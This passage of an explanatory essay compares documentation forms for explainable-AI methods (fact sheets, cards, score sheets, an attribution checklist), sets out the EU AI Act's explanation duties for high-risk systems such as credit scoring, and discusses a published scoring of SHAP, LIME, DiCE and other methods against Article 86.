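- **The method (R4 to R7):** how they treat absent features or make altered copies; how they sample; which mathematical properties the method guarantees; the sample sizes, random seeds and approximation error.
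- **The evidence (R8 to R10):** the result of a test with randomised parameters or data; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could occur in this setting.

The result should let another researcher compute the same weights. LIME's fact sheet doesn't allow this, partly because it omits the size of the neighbourhood, which belongs under R4. R10 would also have covered a weakness that the fact sheet omits. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate against real people but not on the unrealistic altered copies LIME uses, so that LIME's explanations make the model look fair.

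Sarpong and Commey complete the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 features. They use the interventional approach with 1,000 reference cases and compute the Shapley values exactly, so there is no sampling error. They report an infidelity of 0.012 and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), which makes the method understate their joint effect. The entry for R9 omits the measure of stability that the checklist requires.

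The checklist has no items for counterfactuals. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not a standard the field has adopted.

### The four forms compared

| | Fact sheet | FDA researchers' card | Score sheet | Attribution checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | An explanation method | A method used with one model for one task | A whole system | The lists of weights in one study |
| Filled in by | Anyone who knows the method | Probably the device's developer | A buyer, assessor or developer | The study's authors |
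| Truth about the model | U1 | Fidelity | Veracity | R8, R9 |
| Similar cases | S3 | Consistency | None | R9 |
| Repeated runs | S3 | None | None | R7 |
| How far an explanation generalises | F4, U2 | Type of method only | Whether explanations indicate their scope | R1, local or aggregated |
| Audience | O6 | Context of use | Considered before filling in | None |
| Tests with people | V1 | Usefulness | None | None |
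| Information leaks | S1 | None | None | None |
| Result | Descriptions without a total | Descriptions and measurements | Ticks and notes | Enough detail to repeat the calculation |

The fact sheet is still the broadest of the four, and the only one with a field for what an explanation reveals about the training data. A hospital that used only the FDA researchers' card could choose a faithful and useful explanation that also helped an attacker find out who had been a patient. The newer forms tie entries more closely to a particular use. An entry such as "may be unstable" would be hard to fit into the card or the checklist, because both require a measurement.

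### What the AI Act requires

All four forms are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes some explanations compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort the Act's duties into three layers. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

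| Provision | Who must comply | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation of the design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Instructions with the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people can oversee it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

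A bank that built its own forest would have all three duties. A fact sheet could supply some of the information Articles 11 and 13 require, such as the caveats (F9) and the intended uses (O7). It couldn't satisfy Article 86, which entitles the woman to an explanation of her own refusal. The counterfactual about having one loan fewer gives her one element of the decision, but the bank would still have to tell her what part the forest played, for example whether a loan officer reviewed its output.

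Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, so a provider of credit-scoring software has until then to comply with Article 13. The postponement may not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so a bank might have to explain credit refusals before December 2027.

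The Act doesn't name any explanation method, and Leue and colleagues cite Walke and colleagues, who found its rules too abstract to yield specific measures. Sovrano and colleagues add that the law doesn't require an explanation to suit each individual. It can address an average customer, and it needn't be in the recipient's native language if another language is legally binding. On that reading, the bank may send Tom and Maria the same letter, whatever they already believe, so the fact sheet's field for personalisation (U10) goes well beyond what the law requires.

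### Scoring methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to make the duties more concrete by scoring ten model-agnostic methods against them. A legal expert among them decided which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, the expert decided that the explanation must be local, produced after the decision, faithful, robust and low in complexity. The researchers then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, based on the research literature. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed all of them.

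For each group of properties, the score is a weighted average:

group score = Σ (λ × rating) / Σ λ

The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one. The ratings enter the formula as fractions of 5, and the overall score is the average of the group scores. DiCE, a method that searches for several different counterfactuals, gets 1 out of 5 for stability, which is mandatory, and 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which Article 86 only partly requires. Its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.40. The published ratings give these results for Article 86:

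| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Low complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by Shapley values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME ranks last among the nine methods that suit Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as the top three, but by their formula, DiCE and CEM, which both work with contrasts, tie with RuleSHAP.

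They stress that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but the ratings are probably less reliable than the weights. If DiCE's stability rating were 2 instead of 1, its overall score would rise to 0.71 and it would move into second place. A method with the lowest possible rating on everything would still score 0.20.

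SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness comes partly from a 5 for including only features that influence the output. In the loan and debt example, the interventional approach meets this criterion but the conditional approach does not. The rating therefore depends on which approach is used, a choice that Sarpong and Commey would have researchers report under R4.

A larger problem is that the score doesn't measure anything about the person who receives the explanation. Article 86 is meant to help people exercise their rights, for instance by contesting a decision. If a clerk had mistyped the woman's income, SHAP could describe the forest perfectly without revealing the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues would instead show her the bank's data on her, where she would be more likely to find it. A bank can use the scores to rule out methods that misdescribe its model, but it should test the letter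 with applicants before assuming the explanation is meaningful to them.

### Who should fill in the forms

Developers may be reluctant to reveal a system's weaknesses, and Winikoff and colleagues advise assessors to consider this. But the few completed forms suggest that using an outside assessor isn't enough to make a form accurate.

Sokol and Flach assessed LIME as outsiders, since they didn't develop it. Their fact sheet still included a claim about information leaks that contradicted their own definition, and they missed a published test of LIME's consistency. Sarpong and Commey designed their own checklist and had good reason to present it well, but they left out the stability measure in one of their two examples. All three errors could have been made in good faith. A second reader with the form's instructions could have caught the contradiction and the missing measure, but finding the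 published test would have required a literature search.

The three researchers completed score sheets for six systems, and at least one of them had helped develop three of these, including the program that generates medical images. They still recorded that this program couldn't explain any particular image, so people can be candid about their own work when the form has a place to record the weakness. They had not helped develop ChatGPT, and only its developer could have supplied the missing information about veracity.

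It therefore seems best to have different parties fill in different fields. Developers should report what outsiders can't easily find out, such as the settings, the code version and the texts used to train an autoencoder. Someone other than the developers should measure soundness and stability, since these are the results developers would be most tempted to report selectively, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests. The users' organisation should test whether the explanations help, because that depends on its staff and customers.

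An outside assessor also needs to know what counts as good enough. Lago and colleagues leave the thresholds for each application to be defined separately. Until someone sets them for mammograms, an assessor who measures an overlap of 0.33 between a heatmap and the lesion can report the number but can't say whether the device should pass.
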